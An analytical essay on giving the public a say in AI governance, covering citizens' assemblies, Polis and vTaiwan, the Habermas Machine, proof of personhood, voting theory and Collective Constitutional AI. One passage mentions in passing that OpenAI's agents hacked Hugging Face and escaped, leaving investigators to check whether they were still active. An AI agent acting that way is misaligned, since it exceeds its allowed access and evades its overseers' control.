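The assembly presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November, but its members kept meeting until December, after the conference had ended. The negotiators had no duty to reply, and the declaration had no visible influence on the agreement they reached. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) call the assembly a pilot. That seems fair, since it did show that a group like this can work together across languages.

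Its permanent successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly, has better political connections. Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu were among the backers when it launched in New York in September 2024, according to *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* by Patel and Wilson (2025), who both help to run the Assembly. Its first assembly, on climate and food, brought together 100 people for more than 40 hours and worked with the Brazilian government, host of the 2025 climate conference. Davies says this shows how such deliberation can "dock into global decision making" but gives no example of a decision it changed.

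Patel and Wilson said the assembly would begin deliberating on AI in early 2026. In May, Davies was still asking the UN to commit to engaging with a global assembly on AI, partly because that would help raise the money.

### Changes in opinion and changes in law

Assemblies can change their members' minds without changing any policy. In September 2019, more than 500 randomly selected US voters met for a weekend of discussion called America in One Room. Among the Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%. Within days, the US government announced that it would cut the annual limit on refugees from 30,000 to 18,000.

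Ireland provides the best-known example of assemblies leading to new law. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, and 79% of its members voted in favour of allowing same-sex marriage. In a 2015 referendum, 62% of voters agreed. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted supported allowing it without restriction as to reason, and in a May 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. The referendums gave both changes a legitimacy that the assemblies could not have given them alone.

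The Irish assemblies probably did more to make politicians willing to hold the referendums than to change public opinion. Polls already showed majority support for same-sex marriage before the convention met. Irish voters have also rejected proposals that began in an assembly. The convention proposed lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates, which 73% of voters rejected. Another assembly proposed that the constitution oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government weakened this to a promise to "strive" to support care within families, which 74% of voters rejected in 2024.

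France's Citizens' Convention for Climate began work in October 2019 with 150 members and a budget of about €5.4 million. The government asked it how to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Macron promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to voters, to parliament or directly into regulation. The members met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals, none of which went to a referendum. Macron rejected three outright, including a lower motorway speed limit, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours.

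The news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10% of the proposals unchanged, while ministers said they had acted on most of them. Both claims could be true, depending on what counts as acting on a proposal. The members rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. France did get a climate law, but Macron's promise had sounded like L2 or L3 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, and the members received something closer to L1, where the authority interprets their advice.

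Assemblies can cost much less than the French one. Climate Assembly UK had 108 members and cost about £520,000, or about £4,800 a member, compared with about €36,000 a member in France. Either assembly would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on data centres, which raises the question of who should pay.

The clearest change to AI policy came from classroom discussions whose participants were not chosen by lot. Britain's Department for Education commissioned the discussions, which were about generative AI, in 2025, and more than 1,000 students took part over six weeks. They stressed the importance of relationships with their teachers, and the government changed its standards for AI in schools, according to Davies, whose organisation, Connected by Data, worked on the project. The department could act on what it heard because it already wrote the standards.

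*Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) describes assemblies on digital policy in Canada that called for a digital regulator and an ombudsperson. A 2024 government bill proposed similar offices but died when parliament was suspended in 2025. The essays also describe the Paris Citizens' Assembly, a permanent body whose members draft policy with elected councillors. This probably gives it a better chance of influence than a one-off assembly that hands over a report and disbands.

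### Proposals for assemblies on AI

The 2023 article by Landemore, Sorota and Tang appeared a month after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Congress for an AI regulator. Landemore, a political scientist, Sorota, a researcher, and Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, objected that Altman had left out the public. They proposed a global assembly to agree on limits for AI and write a universal bill of rights. Local assemblies would turn these into policies for particular countries, and online consultation would bring in many more people. The UN would commission the process, but separate groups, including leaders in AI, would design and run it. Former assembly members would help govern the process, with a balance between rich and poor countries.

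Tang made a related point to Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Altman had spoken of a global deliberation as a dream scenario, and Tang said it would have to work at several levels at once, with randomly selected assemblies as one of three methods. In October 2026, Tang discussed assemblies again with Kevin Frazier of the legal publication Lawfare. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, introduces the interview by noting that demand for AI regulation has surged but that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. A poll can find that most people want "regulation" when half of them mean protection for children and the other half a halt to training, a difference that an assembly has time to uncover.

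The most developed campaign, the Citizens' Track, wants to make public deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. It grew out of a research symposium held alongside the 2026 AI summit in India, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Citizens' Track on AI lists about 30 supporters, including the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The campaign plans short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. In September 2026 it was designing a toolkit for the community assemblies.

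Its submission to the UN dialogue asked for several things:

- The UN's scientific panel should look for gaps in the evidence on public attitudes.
- The dialogue should name questions for assemblies around the world to discuss, and hear their answers in 2027.
- People affected by AI should help to check whether governments keep their commitments.
- Somebody should track how public input changed the discussions and tell the participants.

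A white paper followed in July. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, summarises it as a plan for "docking points", places in the official process where decision-makers must hear and consider assemblies' conclusions. It also includes a request for funders to pay for local assemblies and for the institutions that would link them to global talks. At the end of July, the campaign published practical recommendations for the next dialogue. In September, the dialogue's co-chairs listed four areas of agreement, which did not include a citizens' track.

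The white paper says participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock", which seems too optimistic. The Irish assemblies helped to break a deadlock, but a single government could then call a referendum, and no international body can do anything similar about AI. A docking point would normally put an assembly at L1, advising a UN dialogue that has no binding powers. Even so, a duty to reply in public would be an improvement on Glasgow.

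In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants a global assembly to help control the speed of AI development, which would require far more power than the Citizens' Track calls for.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

Assemblies seem best suited to deciding what people value and how much risk they will accept for it. An assembly could decide whether faster medical research justifies a somewhat higher risk of cyberattacks, or whether AI companies should have to keep human staff in certain jobs. Experts have no special authority on such questions, which can usually wait a few months without much harm. The French convention did this kind of work when it looked for fair ways to reach a target the government had already set.

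Assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, investigators had to find out quickly how the agents had escaped and whether they were still active. A hundred people chosen by lot would need weeks just to learn what the activity logs meant. Sharing a working attack with them could also help others repeat it.

An assembly can't meet in time to choose an emergency response, but it can set limits on officials beforehand. Before the Fable directive, an assembly could have decided how long a government may cut off foreign users, whether hospitals should keep access, and how soon officials must publish their reasons. Officials could then have acted within 90 minutes, and Anthropic's customers would have known roughly what to expect.

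Afterwards, the same assembly or a new one could judge whether officials had kept to the limits. By then investigators would have established most of the facts, and the remaining questions would be more like those a jury decides, such as whether the danger was serious enough to justify cutting off everybody and whether the government restored access as soon as it reasonably could. The members would need the power to demand documents, or they would have to rely on accounts from the people they were judging.

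*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes a similar division, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts turn them into workable rules. In practice, these tasks are hard to separate. Suppose an assembly says no company may release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If one expert puts the chance for a new model at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 100, whether the company may release it depends on which expert's estimate is used. An assembly could reduce this problem by also saying who should make the estimate and what should happen when experts disagree. Much can also change between an assembly's recommendation and the final wording, as happened with the Irish vote on care.

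### Competence, capture and accountability

There is encouraging but limited evidence that a randomly chosen group can understand AI well enough to make decisions about it, which many people doubt. During Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, 11 members of the public with no particular experience of AI governance spent four days on the People's Panel on AI. They watched the summit's webcasts, questioned experts who had attended, and wrote recommendations that Davies describes as nuanced. However, Davies's organisation ran the panel, and producing sensible recommendations is easier than choosing between two technical standards. Defenders can fairly reply that most members of parliament are not AI experts either, and seldom have four days for a single subject.

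Frontier models appear every few months, so evidence that an assembly hears in its first month may be out of date by its last. Simulating the members with AI would be much faster, but Barry and colleagues' series includes a critique of such simulations for replacing people's voices with an algorithm's version of them. A simulated assembly would be especially ill-suited to controlling AI companies if one of them had trained the model behind it.

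Capture is perhaps the more serious worry. The lottery protects only the choice of members, and even that can fail. In 2018, Ireland's organisers discovered that a recruiter had found seven members through acquaintances instead of at random. After selection, the organisers write the question, choose the speakers and train the facilitators. If AI companies' staff wrote the briefing on safety, even a perfectly representative assembly could easily reach the conclusion the companies wanted. This is the weak point in Landemore and colleagues' proposal to let AI leaders help with the design. To address it, they would also include former assembly members, who at least know from experience how organisers can steer a group.

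Organisers can reduce the risk by letting opposing sides choose equal numbers of speakers, letting members call their own witnesses, publishing all the evidence, and giving the funder no part in running the assembly. These measures would not fully protect an assembly with real power over frontier AI. A company with a release worth billions of dollars could afford to offer each of 100 members a large bribe, and a government could threaten their families. Secret ballots and anonymity would help, as they do for some juries, but would also make it harder for outsiders to see how the assembly reached its decision.

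Nobody can vote assembly members out of office. DemocracyNext sees this as an advantage because the privilege of deciding rotates and nobody keeps it for long. Members also have no election campaigns for companies to fund. But a voter who dislikes their decision has no obvious remedy. Ireland solved this by leaving the final decision to parliament and the voters, who rejected several proposals.

A global assembly would have no world parliament or electorate above it. It could send its conclusions to the UN General Assembly, where many of the voting governments do not answer to their own citizens. It could also send them to national parliaments, which might adopt them in some countries and ignore them in others. For now, it would make sense to give the assembly the right to question companies and governments and to require public answers within, say, 60 days. If its judgement proved good over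 several years, governments would have a better reason to let its decisions bind them.

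## Consulting millions of people online

A citizens' assembly gives at most a few hundred people several days or weeks to think about a question. An online consultation can reach far more people, but most of them spend only a few minutes on it. Turning a million comments into something a government or an AI company could act on is much harder than collecting them, because no official has time to read them all. The best-known software for this, Polis, asks people to vote on one another's statements. Some newer systems use a language model to write a statement on the group's behalf.

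### How Polis works

Polis is open-source software, so anyone can inspect it or run a copy. According to Polis' *Motivation*, its developers wanted it to stay coherent even if millions of people joined one conversation, but it has probably never hosted one that large. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) reports a median of 332 participants across 119 conversations. The largest, held by the German political movement Aufstehen in 2018, had about 33,500.

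A conversation has six steps:

1. Opening statements. The convener, who organises the conversation, writes some short statements, such as "An independent body should test every frontier model before release". The median convener in Gelauff's data wrote 23.
2. Voting. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to each other.
3. New statements. Participants can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. The convener can approve these beforehand or remove them later.
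4. Routing. The software picks each person's next statement semi-randomly. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, it favours statements that are new, that help to show where people stand, or that seem likely to produce consensus.
5. Grouping. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into two to five groups. It uses only their votes, not their age or party.
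6. Ranking. It scores each statement by its support across the groups.

The last step makes Polis a bridging method, which ranks proposals by their support across opposed groups instead of their total support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, the software calculates

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate close to one half while a group has cast few votes.

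Suppose that 116 people discuss data centres and Polis finds a group of 98 and a group of 18, most of whom happen to live near one. Everyone votes on three statements:

| Statement | Agree, of 98 | Agree, of 18 | Support overall | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Companies may build wherever the power grid has room. | 89 | 1 | 78% | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 |
| B. Companies may build only if they bring their own water supply. | 59 | 11 | 60% | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |
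| C. Data centres should benefit local people. | 95 | 17 | 97% | 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.86 |

A easily beats B in a simple vote count, but Polis ranks B far higher because both groups find it acceptable. If all 18 people in the small group had rejected A, its score could not have risen above 0.05, however many others liked it.

### Minority protection and blandness

This near-veto is valuable when the minority would suffer most of the harm, as the neighbours of a data centre might. But the formula protects any group that votes alike. If the 18 were employees of companies that wanted to build data centres, they could also block every proposed limit on them.

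The formula also favours bland statements. Statement C scores best, but a company and its neighbours could agree with it and still disagree about every actual site. Participants who want their statements to score well have a reason to write more like C. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a good consensus should reflect high approval on the issues that matter most in a discussion. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, suggest that moderators or language models could rate how substantial each statement is, so that platitudes count for less in measuring how people disagree. That would improve the scores of other statements, but C could still come first. More simply, the convener could ask about specific choices, though this would give the convener more influence.

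Multiplying the groups' support can also produce odd results. Blair and colleagues imagine 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, and a statement that 60 of them support. Without the small additions, the statement scores 0.36 if 60% of each group support it, but 0.43 if 30 people in each group do, even though most of the larger group is then against it. Remesh, a commercial platform, instead uses the lowest level of support in any group, so it would give the statement a higher score in the first case.

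The groups are less stable than they look. Gelauff regrouped the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number of groups in 42 of them. A different grouping can change which statements appear to bridge a divide. When Blair and colleagues applied Polis's method to approval votes collected during the 2007 French presidential election, it ranked François Bayrou, a centrist with broad support, 11th out of 12 candidates.

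Their alternative uses no fixed groups. To score a statement, it divides people into those who approve and those who disapprove of another statement, measures support for the first statement on both sides, and averages the results over all other statements. Two versions of this method ranked Bayrou first. They were also less affected by missing votes. A typical Polis dataset contains only about 15% of the possible votes, and in simulations with so few votes, Polis's rankings became unreliable.

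Conveners and programmers also have a lot of influence. In Gelauff's data, moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements, though many may have been duplicates or abuse. The routing formula strongly favours agreement. After ten votes, a statement everyone accepts gets 121 times the priority of one everyone rejects, other things being equal. A bug switched these priorities off from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff could identify the bug because the code is public, which is a good argument for using open software in any consultation on AI.

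### What vTaiwan changed

Taiwan has used Polis in national law-making for longer than any other country. In 2014 protesters occupied its parliament over a trade agreement with China. That December the minister Jaclyn Tsai asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. They built vTaiwan, which combines Polis with other online tools and public meetings.

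The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* dates its first test, on how to regulate Uber, to August 2015. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation*, volunteers invited Uber drivers, taxi companies and officials to join a Polis conversation, where participants divided into one group for Uber and one against. The main parties then refined the results at a two-hour public meeting, and officials turned them into a draft bill.

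The number of people involved is uncertain. Bertelsmann Stiftung says more than 4,500 took part on Polis, while Participedia's *vTaiwan* cites a 2017 study that found no more than 2,300 participants in any vTaiwan conversation. The often-quoted figure of 200,000 is the size of the mailing list.

Parliament passed many of the proposals, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung, but the dispute continued. In December 2016, legislators raised the maximum fine for unlicensed ride services to T$25 million (about $780,000), as Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016) reported. Uber suspended its service from 10 February 2017, saying the government was moving away from innovation. The company returned that April, working with licensed car-hire firms. The consultation helped the government write rules, but the government needed fines to make a foreign technology company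 follow them.

vTaiwan's influence is easier to see in other cases. Nesta, a British innovation charity, credits it with a bill on closely held companies that passed through parliament and with settling a dispute over selling alcohol online. Participedia counts thirty issues in all and says that the government carried out over 80% of the proposals, but gives no source for that figure. Even if the figure is right, it would make vTaiwan look more influential than it is, because the government has to agree to each topic before a consultation can go ahead, and ministers could decline any topic on which they did not want advice.

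This is probably the main reason vTaiwan's influence varied. Once a consultation ended, the government was supposed to adopt the result or explain why not, which is stronger than the purely advisory L1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. But the government did not have to start another consultation, and critics complained that Tsai Ing-wen's government made little use of the process after she became president in 2016. The process was also demanding and favoured educated people who were comfortable with technology. A simpler government website, Join, became more popular. Officials must answer any petition there that gathers 5,000 supporters, and 289 of 13,853 proposals had reached that number by June 2022.

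vTaiwan later turned to AI regulation, on a very small scale. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 104 people voted on Polis by 17 December 2024 and that 44 attended a workshop in Taipei three days later. The software found five opinion groups, an average of about 21 people each, in a country of more than 23 million. The participants had also chosen themselves. Such an exercise can produce useful ideas, but it cannot show what the Taiwanese public thinks about AI.

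### Language models that write for a group

Polis can only rank sentences that somebody has already written. A language model can read everyone's opinions and draft a new statement that more of them might accept. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. It works in small groups:

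1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the members see the best few drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts and criticise the winner. The model revises it, and they vote again.

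The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one of them, one member of each group also acted as mediator, writing statements and earning a bonus if the others liked them. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time and rated the machine's statements clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together after the discussion. The main findings held up in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

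The 56% is a modest win over people who were not professional mediators. The machine also did not check facts, and members never spoke to one another, so the process left out much of what happens in a citizens' assembly. Current models would write better than the 2022 model DeepMind used. But well-written statements can persuade people to accept wording that blurs their disagreement, and measuring participants' satisfaction would not reveal this.

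Scaling up from five people would be difficult as well. Suppose groups of five each agree on a statement, every five statements are combined into one in the next round, and so on. Covering a billion people would take 13 rounds. If an uncommon view had a 90% chance of surviving each round, it would have only about a 25% chance of reaching the final text.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, writes that tools that summarise thousands of comments at once can lose minority views. If 200 of 10,000 people worry about how a transit plan will affect one immigrant neighbourhood, the summary may fold their concern into "community impact" or omit it. It may also present a real split as broad agreement. Weinberg wants participants to be able to see how the software classified their comments and flag mistakes. Weinberg also proposes that independent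 testers check whether each tool preserves minority views about as well as human readers do, and that tools that fail be barred from public consultations.

People could check the official summary of a mass consultation quickly by reading a random sample of the answers. If 100 million people each wrote 100 words, one person reading full-time would need more than 300 years to read them all. The same person could read a random sample of 10,000 answers in about nine working days, and a view held by 2% of respondents would appear around 200 times. The reader would notice if the official summary left that view out.

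### Landemore's three tiers

Michiel Bakker, who helped to create the Habermas Machine, suggested in March 2026 that AI models could help to write a global constitution for AI. In August, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, turned this idea into a plan with three tiers:

- Consultation through AI platforms. Models such as ChatGPT and Gemini would ask people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would then combine the answers into an interim draft "within months", with separate results for each region.
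- Live online deliberation. Participants around the world would talk to one another, with AI as a facilitator, and would correct or replace parts of the draft.
- Citizens' assemblies. Local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The UN would be the natural convener.

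Landemore would prefer to begin with in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, but doubts there is enough time. The plan therefore produces a rough draft quickly and improves it if time allows. This is a sensible way to handle the conflict between speed and inclusion, since a draft would exist even if the later tiers came too late.

The first tier could probably collect answers in the time Landemore gives it. Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 users in one week in 2025, and OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026. But people must also agree on the questions, translate them, check the drafts and handle complaints about the wording. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which took governments nearly two years to draft when the UN had fewer than 60 members. Companies could work faster than diplomats, but perhaps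 only by consulting fewer people about the process.

The third tier would take much longer. Even a single global assembly on AI was still seeking the UN's commitment in May, and assemblies in dozens of countries would need far more money and official backing. None of the tiers could respond to an emergency like the Fable directive.

Landemore admits that a document based on "a massive but possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity" would have limited legitimacy. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. The example is less reassuring than she suggests, because American women gained a constitutional right to vote only in 1920, after decades of campaigning and 131 years after the US constitution took effect. If funding ran out after the first tier, a draft written through company chatbots could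 remain the standard text because it was the only one. If the draft expired after, say, two years, its sponsors would have a reason to organise the later tiers.

The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore expects states and companies that refused to take part to face consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research or chip supplies. But American companies design most AI chips, so it is unclear who could exclude the United States.

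### People the platforms miss

A billion users is about an eighth of the world's population, and the users of different chatbots overlap. OpenAI and Google do not offer ChatGPT or Gemini in mainland China. Landemore asks Chinese technology leaders to help, but the Chinese government might not allow frank answers about who should control AI. About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, and most of them are poor.

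A larger sample doesn't correct this kind of bias. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted that President Roosevelt would lose. He won with 61% of the vote. The magazine had found many of its respondents through lists of car and telephone owners. George Gallup correctly predicted the winner with a far smaller but better-chosen sample.

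For AI, organisers could interview a random sample of people in each country, face to face where necessary, and compare their answers with the online ones. The World Values Survey already studies people's values in dozens of countries in roughly this way, but each round takes several years. A much shorter survey of perhaps 1,000 people in each of 50 countries might take months. It would cost more than a chatbot consultation, but governments would learn much more from it about what people in general want.

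### Fake participants and proof of personhood

The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet regulation in 2017. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that submitted 8.5 million, and a 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million on the other side. Many of the fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but a language model could now word each one differently.

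Polis is built for easy access and usually recognises participants only by a cookie in their browser, so a person who deletes the cookie counts as somebody new. Gelauff excluded two conversations because of doubts about their votes. Cheats can also exploit a bridging method by posing as members of an opposing group. In the data-centre example, a company could create 80 accounts that voted like the neighbours on everything except statement A, which they supported. If Polis put these accounts in the small group, A would have 81 agreements out of 98 there. Its score would rise from 0.09 to 0.74, and it would appear to have won over its opponents.

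Proof of personhood is a way to show that each participant is a real person who takes part only once, ideally without revealing who they are. An issuer checks each person, for instance by inspecting a passport or scanning their eyes, and gives them a digital credential that generates a different code for each consultation. Organisers can reject repeated codes but cannot connect one person's answers across consultations.

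Every issuer has drawbacks. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and people in authoritarian countries may reasonably doubt that a government credential keeps them anonymous. World, a private project that scans people's irises, doesn't need passports, but several governments, concerned about privacy, have ordered it to stop collecting scans. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded World, so using it to consult people about AI would let his other venture decide who counts as a person. Accepting credentials from several independent issuers would be better, although people could then try to register with more than one. No credential can stop its holder from selling it or pasting in a chatbot's answer.

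Organisers could avoid much of the problem of fake accounts by letting anyone suggest a statement but restricting who can vote. Suggestions would need few checks, because a good idea is useful whoever wrote it. A random sample of people whose identities the organisers had verified would then vote on the statements. Fake accounts could still flood the consultation with suggestions, but they could not make an unpopular one win.

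### Compressed values and dependence on AI companies

Models that summarise the world's opinions can also skew the summaries towards the models' own values. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with World Values Survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. The models also tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than people around the world hold. A draft constitution based on their summaries could therefore make a narrow set of values look like global agreement.

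One of her remedies is to have several models debate the draft and record the positions they take and abandon. This would help outsiders see how the text changed, but models trained on similar data may overlook the same things. Reporting results by region would preserve some differences, though not those within a country. The human deliberation in the second and third tiers would be a better check, but it may not happen.

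Another remedy is to stop looking for a single consensus. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes the problem of choosing a fixed number of statements that fairly represent everyone's views. Under one version, any tenth of the participants who agreed with one another would be entitled to one statement in a list of ten. The 18 neighbours of the data centre would qualify, even if the other 98 people disliked their statement. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, in which participants felt that a summary produced by a social-choice method represented them better than Polis's did. Such a list would be less convenient for politicians than one agreed text, but it would show them where people disagree.

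Dependence on AI companies is the most serious weakness in Landemore's plan. She suggests that the heads of those companies may be best placed to run a global deliberation, because no government has their reach. But if OpenAI ran it, the company would be asking people who should govern OpenAI, and its own model would summarise the answers. It could influence the result without inventing replies, for example by asking about "innovation" before "risk" or by inviting its keenest users first. Weinberg compares privately controlled deliberation tools to privatised election infrastructure and wants public funding for open-source alternatives, along with international standards for certifying them. Landemore wants the UN to ensure that a process begun by technology companies does not remain under their control.

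AI companies could give a consultation access to their users without controlling how it is run. An independent body could write the questions, choose which users to invite and publish its method before collecting any answers. It could then ask several research groups to summarize the answers, each using a different model. The groups should have secure access to the answers, because free text often reveals who wrote it. At least one of the models should have published weights and run on public computers. If the summaries differed on what people wanted, human readers could check the original answers to find out why.

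## Public input into the rules and training of AI models

A consultation changes an AI model only if someone turns its results into training data, written rules or a decision about release. Most attempts so far have concerned written rules. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on, and OpenAI and Meta have run their own consultations. Each company decided how much of the results to use.

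### Where a collective choice could enter

A developer trains a language model on a huge amount of text, then adjusts its behaviour with human ratings or written principles, tests it, releases it and goes on changing it. Bachmann and colleagues match these stages to problems that social choice theory already covers:

| Stage | What the public could decide | Voting problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving a use | Which tests the finished system must pass, and with what scores | Choosing several winners (tests); taking the median (scores) |
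| Training data | What share should come from news, books or social media | Dividing a fixed total |
| Human ratings | Which label is right when raters disagree | Choosing one winner, or recording the split |
| Written principles | Which values the model should follow | Choosing several winners |
| Evaluation and release | Whether the system has met the requirements | A yes-or-no vote |
| Changes after release | Which sources the model should consult, and how much | Dividing a fixed total |

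The median is useful because extreme answers barely move it. Suppose five people name the highest error rate they would accept in medical advice, and their answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 50%. The average is about 12%, but the median is 3%, and it would still be 3% if the last person had said 90%.

The human ratings used to train AI models already work a little like votes, though few developers see them that way. Paid raters pick the better of two answers, and developers usually treat disagreements between raters as noise. If 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like gentle ones, the model may learn to be blunt with everybody. A developer that recorded the split could at least offer both styles.

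The public has less to contribute on a model's internal design, which is too technical for most people to judge, though they may still care how much electricity the model uses. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can easily cite technical constraints to justify ignoring public opinion altogether.

### Choosing a constitution by vote

In AI development, a constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train a model. Choosing one from a longer list of proposals is a case of multi-winner voting, because several proposals can win. Suppose that 100 people fall into two groups, that the constitution has room for two principles, and that people can approve as many of these four as they like:

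| Principle | Approve, of 60 | Approve, of 40 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct: answer controversial questions directly | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| No lectures: never moralise at the user | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Safety: put vulnerable users first | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Brief: keep answers short | 30 | 20 | 50 |

If the principles with the most approvals win, the constitution contains Direct and No lectures, and the group of 40 gets nothing.

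Proportional approval voting gives minorities more weight. Each voter gives a constitution one point if it contains one principle they approve, and another half point if it contains a second. Direct and No lectures score 60 + 55/2 = 87.5, while Direct and Safety win with 60 + 40 = 100, the highest score of any pair.

A bridging method ranks principles by their support in both groups. Polis's formula puts Brief well ahead of Direct, which comes second, because Brief is the only principle approved by at least one person in each group.

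All three constitutions include Direct, but their second principles differ even though the votes were the same. The choice between the rules depends partly on what is at stake. Leaving out 40% of people matters little if they only want a friendlier tone, but much more if they want protection from serious harm.

### Why no voting rule is neutral

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty has no complete solution. He considered rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and set four conditions that seem reasonable:

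- The rule works whatever rankings the voters submit.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how voters order those two.
- There is no dictator, a voter whose preferences the group always follows.

No rule meets all four. To see how the problem arises, suppose three equally large groups vote on releasing a model. Customers prefer a full release, then a release to vetted partners, then no release. Cautious voters prefer a release to vetted partners, then no release, then a full release. The third group prefers no release, then a full release, then a release to vetted partners, which would give the model only to a privileged few.

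Full release then beats vetted partners by two groups to one, vetted partners beat no release, and no release beats full release. If the chair holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the order determines the outcome, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. For example, if the first vote is between vetted partners and no release, vetted partners win and then lose to full release.

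Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result in the 1970s. If a voting rule picks one winner from three or more options that could win, and no voter is a dictator, somebody will sometimes do better by voting insincerely.

Choosing the rule for combining votes is therefore a use of power, and a company that chooses the rule after seeing the votes may be able to choose the result. The theorems also show that no procedure can simply determine what humanity wants in every case where people disagree.

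But they do not show that all rules are equally bad, or that a company may as well decide alone. A company that did so would be the dictator that Arrow's fourth condition rules out. Majority rule works well when there are only two options. When people are choosing a number, such as the error rate to allow in medical advice, and each prefers results closer to their own choice, the median works well and nobody gains by exaggerating. Arrow's theorem also does not show how often a rule will fail in practice.

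One of the tests Bachmann and colleagues suggest compares a model's answers with and without the public's input. If the people consulted prefer the answers produced without their input, something has gone wrong. Organisers can also reduce suspicion by choosing the counting rule before the vote and publishing the anonymised votes, so that critics can recount them under other rules.

### Collective Constitutional AI

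Anthropic ran its 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco. As Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe it, the process had six steps:

1. Recruitment. A survey company found 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The organisers accepted only people who had some familiarity with generative AI, because others had sent in confused answers during a pilot.
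2. Voting. Participants used a version of Polis that made them vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, abuse and statements it considered irrelevant or unworkable, which left 275.
4. Selection. Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers took the statements with the most support across both, until they had 95 distinct ideas.
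5. Rewriting. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. Training. For each of many prompts, a grader model judged which of two answers better fitted a principle. These judgements then trained the final model to prefer answers of that kind.

The researchers chose the number 95 to match Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 ideas. They knew that training worked at that length and wanted a fair comparison. These reasons were sensible, but they meant that the length of the company's document determined how many of the public's statements were included. The cut-off score was 0.72 and the median statement scored 0.70, so a slightly longer list would probably have included statements with nearly as much support.

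Participants agreed on most statements, so another voting rule might have produced a similar list. The method left out statements without enough support in both groups, including one that AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that was nearly the opposite. The public constitution therefore gave the model no guidance on that conflict, and Huang and colleagues say they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

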